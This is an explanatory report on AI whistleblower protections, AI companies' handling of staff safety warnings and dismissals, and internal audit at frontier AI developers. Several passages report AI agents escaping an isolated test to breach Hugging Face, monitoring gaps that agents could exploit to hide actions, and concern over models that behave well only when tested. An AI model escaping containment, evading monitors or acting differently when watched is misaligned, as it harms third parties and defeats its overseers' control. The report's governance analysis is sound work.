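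A worker could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone inside the company who could act on the report. A worker who won a retaliation case would get her job back, with double back pay and compensatory damages. An engineer on $400,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest, instead of $600,000. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

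Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as offering six years to file a claim. But that limit applies to lawsuits, and a worker must complain to the Labor Department before suing. For that complaint, the bill uses the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure but sets its own, longer limit. Unless Congress adds a similar clause, an AI worker who believes she has six years could lose her claim after three months.

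Supporters want other changes. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a proposal from two AI safety organisations, would forbid employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to impede reports, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations. It would let a judge act against retaliation before the case is over, as in California. Much like the European rule, it would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

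In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley's original bill already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

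*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of 1 December, lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defence bill, above all limits on AI chip exports. The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If neither bill has made the protections law by then, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### Federal rules that could displace state ones

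The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July 2026, could affect California's protections without mentioning retaliation. It came from the Great American AI Act, a broad draft with whistleblower protections that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 and then divided into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act contains the safety rules for the most advanced models. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

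Whistleblower protection isn't on that list, so California's ban on retaliation might remain in force. But most California employees are protected only when they report a breach of law. If federal law cancelled the state requirement that companies follow their published safety frameworks, an employee who reported that her company had ignored its framework would no longer be reporting a breach of state law. To be protected, she would need a federal duty to replace the state one, and a law that protected her for reporting a breach of that federal duty.

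This risk has shrunk. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn the clause into a federal minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast noted ten days later that she had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Whistleblower protection might become part of the bargain, and Broadband Breakfast asks whether industry would accept it in exchange for a single national rulebook.

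Utah's HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, but it failed in 2026 after the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

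### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on the state's existing whistleblower statute, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That statute, Section 740 of the Labor Law, protects people who report dangerous but lawful activity better than a copy of SB 53 would have. It covers current and former employees, and individual contractors who work for a business. They need only reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law, or that its activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

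Section 740 requires a worker to try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't correct it. She has two years to sue and can ask for a jury.

Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. Since 2025, the state's separate, general Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report to a government agency what they believe in good faith is a substantial and specific danger. Illinois courts consider how independently a person works when deciding whether she is a contractor, so the Act would protect some people as employees even though their contracts call them contractors.

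### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, self-employed people, shareholders, trainees, and people working for contractors and suppliers. It also protects relatives who might suffer at work because of the report. LawAI notes that California's SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, although spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

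The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can describe a suspected breach in any official EU language and attach evidence in any relevant format. The tool encrypts the report and lets the sender receive questions and updates anonymously. For the tool's first eight months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not yet cover breaches of the AI Act as such, so anonymity was the main safeguard for people who used it.

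The AI Office can do more with a report than California's agencies can. Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

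The weakness is that a worker must still report a breach of a rule, or at least conduct that defeats the rule's purpose. National law also matters because she would bring a retaliation claim in a national court. If a country's whistleblower law lists the subjects it covers, a court may have to decide whether she can rely on the AI Act when parliament has not yet added it to the list.

### One disclosure under each law

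Suppose a developer hires a self-employed contractor to test a new model that can carry out cyberattacks. She finds that the system meant to record and check the model's actions has been off for three weeks. She tells the project manager, who does nothing. She then reports it to a government body, and the developer ends her contract.

| Law | Does it protect her? | What she would have to rely on |
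|---|---|---|
| Existing federal law | Probably not | A link to securities fraud or another violation with its own whistleblower statute |
| California's SB 53 | Only if a court treats her as an employee | A breach of the developer's safety framework, or a catastrophic risk |
| New York's section 740 | Probably | A substantial and specific danger |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Depends on how independently she works | A substantial and specific danger |
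| Proposed federal law | Probably, if Congress passes it | Failure to respond appropriately to such a danger |
| EU directive | Possibly | A breach of the AI Act |

In California, a contractor who reports that a developer switched off monitoring during tests must first show that she counts as an employee. The state defines "employee" broadly, so she may be able to argue this if she works full time for one company. Her protection then depends partly on what the developer has promised. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer promised continuous monitoring during tests, it broke the law by switching monitoring off. If it promised only "appropriate oversight", she has to argue that the oversight was not appropriate,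 or show that she had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. Staff therefore have less protection when the developer's framework is vague.

New York law offers her the clearest protection, and she has already told a manager. She would have difficulty showing that the danger was "specific", because the model has not attacked anyone and the developer would argue that a gap in monitoring is only a missing precaution. Her case would be stronger if she could show what the model could do during those three weeks and which outside systems it could reach.

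Under the proposed federal law, she would also have to identify her employer correctly, and the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for her work. Here the developer pays her directly, but if a staffing agency paid her, the developer could ask the agency to remove her and then deny being her employer. An external assessor's staff would have a similar problem if the developer stopped hiring the firm.

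In the EU, the whistleblower directive clearly covers contractors, but the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a contractor reported a danger in a model under test, the developer would argue that the exemption applied. The contractor could reply that developers must also reduce the systemic risks that arise from developing their models. Her case would be stronger if the developer already sold an earlier version of the same model in Europe, and weaker if it never released the model she reported.

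A whistleblower's protection depends on where she works as well as where she sends her report. A contractor in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, and the office may be able to act against a developer that sells in Europe. But if the developer identifies her and ends her contract, she would probably have to sue under American law. The recipients listed in SB 53 include the Attorney General and federal authorities, but a European regulator is neither, so the law may not protect a report sent only to the AI Office.

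## How have AI companies treated warnings from their own staff?

The law protects AI staff unevenly, so their protection depends largely on their employers' contracts and policies. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The news site Vox made the terms public that month.

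Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, although he expected that keeping the right to speak would cost him about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He thought this loss was certain, whereas the engineer in the earlier calculation only risked losing that much.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained such powers and bore his signature. This doesn't prove that he knew, because he may have signed them without reading them. Within days OpenAI told most former staff that it was releasing them from the promise. The company may well never have used the clause, but former employees who believed the threat would still have kept quiet.

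In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI staff published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". According to Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They asked AI companies to

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid former staff to criticise them
- create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators
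- support open criticism, so long as staff protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who go public after the official channels have failed

The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) describes the aim as letting researchers raise concerns internally and with the public. OpenAI had met most of the first request in the letter by dropping the exit terms. The letter's last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee judge when the official channels have failed. Sherry reports that Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had already taken his concerns directly to Altman, urging him the year before to "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman claimed to agree but very little changed.

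In July 2024, whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive their right to a whistleblower award and to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators. Such terms would conflict with the SEC rule against impeding reports. No SEC action over the agreements is publicly known.

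Five senators also wrote to Altman that month, after a report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of a new model (Whistleblower Network News). In the letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, they asked whether OpenAI itself had the whistleblowing channels and strict rules against retaliation that it required of its suppliers.

Other companies besides OpenAI have used non-disparagement clauses. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included them, and said it would stop. In March 2025 Meta enforced one by obtaining an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her memoir criticising the company.

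### What the companies' policies promise

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Anthropic put its main commitments on safety reports into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Google and Meta have company-wide codes of conduct that ban retaliation, and xAI has a short passage in its risk management framework. The table shows what these texts promised in 2024 and 2025. "Unclear" means no public commitment is known, although a company may have internal rules that go further.

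| Company | Who investigates | Do reports reach the board? | May staff tell outsiders? | Does it publish results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unclear whether anyone outside the company does | Unclear | Government agencies | No commitment known |
| Anthropic | The officer in charge of the policy | Yes, the substantial cases, and reports about that officer | Staff may raise safety concerns publicly despite a non-disparagement clause | No commitment known |
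| Google DeepMind | Google's compliance staff | Accounting complaints do; unclear for AI safety | Unclear, beyond what the law guarantees | No commitment known |
| Meta | Unclear for AI safety | Accounting complaints do; unclear for AI safety | Unclear, beyond what the law guarantees | No commitment known |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Government agencies, about imminent threats to public safety | No commitment known |

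California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel and to show their directors the reports that come through it. An employee deciding whether to report would also want to know how many earlier reports led to a change and what happened to the people who made them, but none of these companies is known to have promised to publish that.

Anthropic's terms were the most specific, but its reporting process covered breaches of its own policy, so an employee who thought the policy itself was too weak had no breach to report. The published terms of all five companies also left unclear what a safety researcher may tell a colleague at an outside research group. In 2026, three OpenAI employees lost their jobs in a dispute over a very similar question.

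### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's most serious known incident, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The New York Times reported this exchange, according to a letter from members of Congress described in Constantin (2026), *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*. Constantin does not name the two employees or say whether they were among the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

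In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks without human direction, escaped a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and took source code and other data.

OpenAI also had a more direct sign of trouble. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models under test had reached the open internet by 26 May, at least five weeks before the breach, and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI conceded in its August report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

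The executives' reported answer sounds damning in hindsight, but staff at a company that tests many models probably raise many concerns, and nobody outside knows how many of them came to nothing. A manager who stopped work for each one would release very little. These two employees, however, were asking for better monitoring, a much smaller step than cancelling a model. Constantin reports that in late October OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. The replay was an easier test than the real attack, because the people who built the monitors knew what the attack looked like, but it still suggests that the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

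Outsiders learned of the warnings late. Representative Greg Casar of Texas and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August about security lapses at both companies. Casar called both replies insufficient, partly because neither company had released the logs he asked for (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). The lawmakers later complained that OpenAI's reply, dated 31 August, had not mentioned the staff warnings.

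### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. One of their main concerns was the "chain of thought", the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Researchers can read these notes to see what a model is planning, and OpenAI used them to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Some new designs would let a model reason at length while writing down less.

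The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid such designs. Balesni sent a link to about two dozen OpenAI staff, including the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

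Meanwhile OpenAI had allowed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to conduct a limited inquiry into the breach. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and argued internally that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so talking to him became part of Korbak's job. The two men talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

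On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source. Later that month its security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found disappearing messages turned on in some of the chats with Greenblatt. According to Balesni, they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) dates the firings to 1 October.

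The researchers gave their version in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source of the article, which they say damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reprinted in full. It gave further details to NPR, whose report KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

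| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | The stated reasons were a pretext | Breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Contact with outside groups | Part of their jobs, and no confidential information left the company | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary good security | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason |
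| Wang's access to an executive's email | Left over from recruiting work; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | No objection to the access itself |
| Explanation | Given verbally, without details | Employment matters are private; there was a further breach of trust that the letter doesn't mention |

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and had openly raised concerns. They also agree that Korbak and Balesni had communicated with Greenblatt, partly through an app the company had not approved, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. OpenAI has not said publicly what information any of the three mishandled or who received it, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

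They disagree about permission and motive. Balesni says he was authorised to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says that internal policies for the breach investigation were still developing while he worked on it. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of its policies as "clear", but a general rule on confidential documents can be clear even if nobody has decided how it applies to an outside investigator.

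OpenAI tolerated criticism and warnings from its staff, at least for a time, which doesn't fit well with the simplest accusation, that it fires people for criticising it. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI and sides with the researchers, quotes Korbak as writing publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to write it. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%.

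A narrower accusation, about the three researchers' outside ties, is harder to dismiss. All three were unusually close to outside safety groups or to campaigns for industry-wide limits, and Balesni says he was told that he talked to such groups too much. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem. The company may have objected to something she did with an email, but it hasn't explained. The researchers also mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised the rumours with them.

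Both accounts could be partly true. An employer may find a real breach of policy and punish it more harshly because the employee has been a nuisance. The "contributing factor" test allows for such mixed motives, but it applies only where a statute covers the report. Redwood is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI, so California's SB 53 would probably not protect a disclosure made only to Greenblatt.

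Records could settle some of the disagreement. Email logs should show how often Wang opened the executive's messages, and Balesni's authorisation may exist in writing. The Signal chats are less likely to help, since disappearing messages can delete evidence both for and against the sender.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to search for the leak, because the design of a leading model is a valuable secret. But the search exposed the private contacts of people who may have leaked nothing. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from one party to the dispute, but it is plausible, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can hardly be sure of avoiding it.

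#### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. He says that the company had objected to a memo he sent to the board about weak security, and that its official reason for firing him was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. He says he had checked the document for secrets before sharing it. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

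In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

Zvi quotes Girish Sastry, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks the company has a habit of giving "vague explanations" and expecting people to forget them. The repetition should make outsiders more suspicious, but it is weak evidence, because only disputed dismissals reach the newspapers and because a company with many outspoken employees will sometimes fire one for an unrelated reason.

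Campaigners were less cautious. One, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), accused Altman of "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". Koch and his two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They don't address whether the researchers had permission to share that information. The timing was certainly poor, since Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" less than three weeks earlier.

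### Has anyone answered since?

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again and asked him to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

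No public reply was known by early December. OpenAI may have answered privately, since it did reply to Casar in August. It did not have to answer the letter, because the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not issue subpoenas. But Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

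California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He called the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable" and blamed an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He counts the breach as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

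The case concerns the tests, and the press accounts mention no claim about the dismissals. It may still be the best chance to learn how executives treated the earlier warnings. If the breach was foreseeable, the state will want to show who foresaw it, and it can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over the messages in which the two employees predicted it.

Nobody has announced an independent review of the dismissals, and the three researchers are not known to have sued. OpenAI's own security team ran the investigation, and its research leaders defended the result. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and on 16 November it announced agreements with four outside assessors, but Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of Altman's promise. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders. That request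 would be easy to meet, but no such rules are public.

### Anthropic and its critics

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic at the time, wrote on X that Coxon was "correct". He added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*).

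There are no known reports of Anthropic disciplining Hubinger or threatening Coxon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed slower development within days of the resignation, but Altman did too, so this doesn't distinguish the two companies. Both men may have been responding to the public alarm as much as to Coxon.

These cases do not show that Anthropic treats dissent better. Coxon had already resigned, so the company could not dismiss him. Hubinger expressed an opinion and apparently revealed no secrets, and OpenAI had let its own staff publish equally bleak opinions. Anthropic has not publicly faced a comparable case, in which a critic inside the company is also suspected of passing technical information to an outside group.

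Anthropic gave its staff a written rule of a kind that OpenAI's researchers say they lacked. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic agreed in October to let METR staff work inside the company, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including the design of its models. That exception covers much the same subject as the leak at OpenAI. A researcher worried about a new, less readable design would therefore be forbidden to describe it to METR, but she would know that beforehand.

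Anthropic is not especially open about its incidents. Rep. Greg Casar asked the company how often in the past year one of its models had acted outside its authorised limits during internal use. According to his office, Anthropic's reply did not address the question.

### What happened to senior managers?

No senior manager at either company is reported to have lost a job, a bonus or any shares over the incidents of 2026. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were still in office on 18 November, when they appeared together at a conference in New York. Brockman said there that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. This correction was expensive for the company but did not sanction any individual.

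Sanctions may have occurred without outsiders knowing. A board can cut a bonus, give a formal warning or take a manager off a project without announcing it, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish executive pay because it is not a listed company. Anthropic was due to list its shares on 19 November. Once listed, it will have to disclose its top executives' pay each year, which could reveal a large cut.

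A pay cut would hardly affect Altman, who in 2024 had no stake in OpenAI and a salary of $65,000, according to Sherry. Unless that has changed, his board has little to recover from him and could punish him seriously only by removing him. It removed him in November 2023, partly for a lack of candour with its members, but reinstated him within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

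It is also early to expect action against individual executives, since regulators took years to reach those at Wells Fargo. The California suit was weeks old in early December, and press accounts describe a claim against the company and do not mention individual executives. The executives who reportedly put the shipping date ahead of better monitoring have not been publicly named.

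## How could internal audit work at a frontier AI developer?

By late May 2026, OpenAI staff had noticed that models under test had reached the open internet. An internal audit team could have asked who was informed and what they did about it, and could have reported an inadequate response to the board. There is little public evidence that any AI developer has given someone this job for its safety work.

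### The case for an audit team

Schuett starts with the tests developers run to find dangerous capabilities. A developer may not test for a capability at all, or a laboratory result may not hold in real use. The people who built the model may play down a bad result. Most tests also record what a model does without explaining why, which would be a serious gap if a model learned to behave well only when tested. An auditor can ask how the company chose its tests, try to predict new results from old ones, and sit in on the meetings where researchers interpret results.

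Schuett also wants directors to have a second source of information. A chief risk officer tells them how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive tells them how far to trust that estimate. He mentions the OpenAI board's brief removal of Sam Altman, but doesn't claim that auditors would have changed the outcome. Staff could bring concerns to the auditors too. Because auditors answer to the board but work within the company's security controls, a worried engineer would not have to take secrets outside the company.

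*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, explains how to begin. The board adopts a charter that gives auditors access to documents, meetings and staff. It appoints a chief audit executive, who starts with two full-time auditors and expands to between three and five over two years. Schuett suggests assigning at least two people to each audit and allowing two to four weeks, so one pair could finish between 12 and 24 audits a year if it did nothing else. The auditors might recalculate a risk estimate, or ask an engineer to break a rule on purpose to see whether anyone notices.

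He concedes that auditors slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months to that. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but nobody had studied it at AI companies, and he calls the benefits "somewhat speculative". In a survey he cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that these companies should have an internal audit team, though this is evidence only that the idea is popular.

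Few people know both AI and auditing, and this may be the most serious limit on internal audit at an AI developer. In Ege's data on ordinary companies, those with more competent internal auditors had less misconduct, but the auditors' objectivity was not related to misconduct. Even an independent team would mostly give unfounded reassurance if it couldn't tell a good safety test from a bad one.

### What to audit, and who should do it

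*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, which Gomez and four colleagues published in December 2025, sets out practical choices for designing one. Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions.

| Subject of the audit | Example of a question | How soon the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the filters stop dangerous requests? | Quickly, as attackers find new tricks | High |
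| Surrounding systems | Would anyone notice a model leaving its test environment? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Can the safety staff stop a release? | Slowest | Low |

Reviewing only written procedures is the cheapest kind of audit, but it can also be the most misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Auditors who read only the procedures might have been satisfied. A developer with a small audit team should probably begin with the systems around its models, because the known failures of 2026 involved test environments that leaked and monitoring that came too late. Ordinary IT auditors can also do much of this work.

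Using employees for internal audit keeps the company's secrets inside, but employees seem less independent than an outside firm, and an auditor recruited from the safety team may have to audit a control she designed. An outside firm can start sooner, but it may hope to sell the company other services. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

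Gomez and colleagues favour having the company employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists as needed. The executive can decide how much each specialist sees, and is still at the company a year later to check whether anyone fixed the problems the audit found.

What auditors can conclude depends on what they can access. They can judge whether a control is well designed from policies and system documentation, but they need interviews, incident records and logs to learn whether it works. Few audits require access to the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. If the company refuses necessary access, the auditors should say in their report that they can offer only limited assurance.

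Audits are harder to time at a frontier AI developer than in most industries. Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a developer could release three more models before auditors return to a finding. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits of governance, more frequent ones after a serious incident, and unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks. Software can check some system controls continuously. Each extra audit takes safety staff's time, which is a reason not to audit everything every quarter.

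Reporting to the board gives auditors little protection at a company whose founder controls the votes. Anthropic has a partial safeguard in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

### What developers have so far

Schuett found no public evidence that the leading developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Google's parent company and Meta have internal auditors, like most listed companies, but he saw no sign of an internal audit team at Google DeepMind. Gomez and colleagues report that by late 2025 outsiders were testing particular models and certifying information security, but there was little evidence that anyone checked whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

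The frameworks provide for some internal challenge. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments. Anthropic has an officer in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a team that tries to show how its safety methods could fail. In the three lines model, these are second-line roles, because the people in them help run the safety programme that an internal auditor would examine.

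A stock market listing could bring internal audit to more developers. The New York Stock Exchange requires every listed company to have an internal audit function and gives newly listed ones a year to set it up, while Nasdaq has no such rule. But a team set up to satisfy a stock exchange will naturally begin with the accounts.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with safety directly. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under commitment 8, signatories must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the owners, and who assures the board that these arrangements work. This is close to the three lines model. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code lets companies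 choose who provides the assurance, so a developer could comply with a well-staffed audit team or try to do so with much less.

Signatories also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

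### Auditing one claim

Suppose a developer tells its board, "We monitor every workload in which a model uses tools." A workload is a job running on the company's computers, and a tool is anything that lets a model act, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The figures below are invented.

The auditors first define the claim's terms. The claim might cover only products that customers use, or it might include training runs and safety tests, where OpenAI's agents caused a lot of trouble. "Monitor" could mean just storing a log that nobody reads. The auditors decide that the claim covers every job in September in which a model could use a tool, including training and tests. They count a job as monitored if a full record of the model's actions reaches a system that can raise an alarm within minutes.

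Next, the auditors need a complete list of workloads. The monitoring team's list has 9,400, but an unmonitored workload is unlikely to be on it. The auditors therefore compile their own list from the software that assigns jobs to machines and from the passwords and keys that models need to use tools. They find 600 entries that are not on the monitoring team's list. Of these, 560 are duplicates or jobs whose tools were switched off. The other 40 are real workloads, all belonging to a research group that runs its own machines, and they show that the claim is false before the auditors have drawn a sample.

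The auditors then pick 60 of the 9,400 listed workloads at random. For each one they compare the monitoring record with the tool's own log. Suppose they find no gap. If a fraction p of the workloads had a gap, the chance of finding none in 60 would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the auditors can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of the workloads have a gap, which could still mean about 460 workloads. To bring the limit down to 1%, they would need to check 299 workloads and find no gap in any of them.

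A random sample is also a poor way to find a rare, dangerous problem. Suppose 94 of the 9,400 workloads give the model unusually wide permissions, and all the gaps are among those. A random sample of 60 would miss all 94 about 55% of the time. The auditors should check all 94 and sample the rest.

Even a connected workload may not be fully monitored. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Internal auditors can look for such problems by planting harmless actions that should set off an alarm.

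They also trace 40 real alerts from the alarm to the decision. Staff investigated 31 on time and six late, and closed three without reading them. OpenAI's experience in May suggests that a company can pass every technical test and still fail this test of how staff handle alerts.

The report to the board could then be short:

- The claim is false. One research group ran 40 workloads without monitoring in September.
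- We found no gap in a random sample of 60 others, but up to about 5% of them could have one.
- Staff closed three of the 40 alerts we followed without reading them.

Managers may prefer to write that "monitoring covers more than 99% of workloads". That is accurate as a count, since 9,400 of the 9,440 workloads on the list are monitored, and it would give the directors no reason to ask a question. If the company has also published the claim in its safety framework, it may have broken the rule in California's SB 53 against materially false statements.

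New workloads start every day, so the result goes out of date quickly. The company could have software compare the lists every night, which would leave the auditors free to test the alarms and how people respond to them.

### How outside checks fit

A good internal audit might convince the board but nobody else. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance, and they propose four levels of outside audit.

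| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
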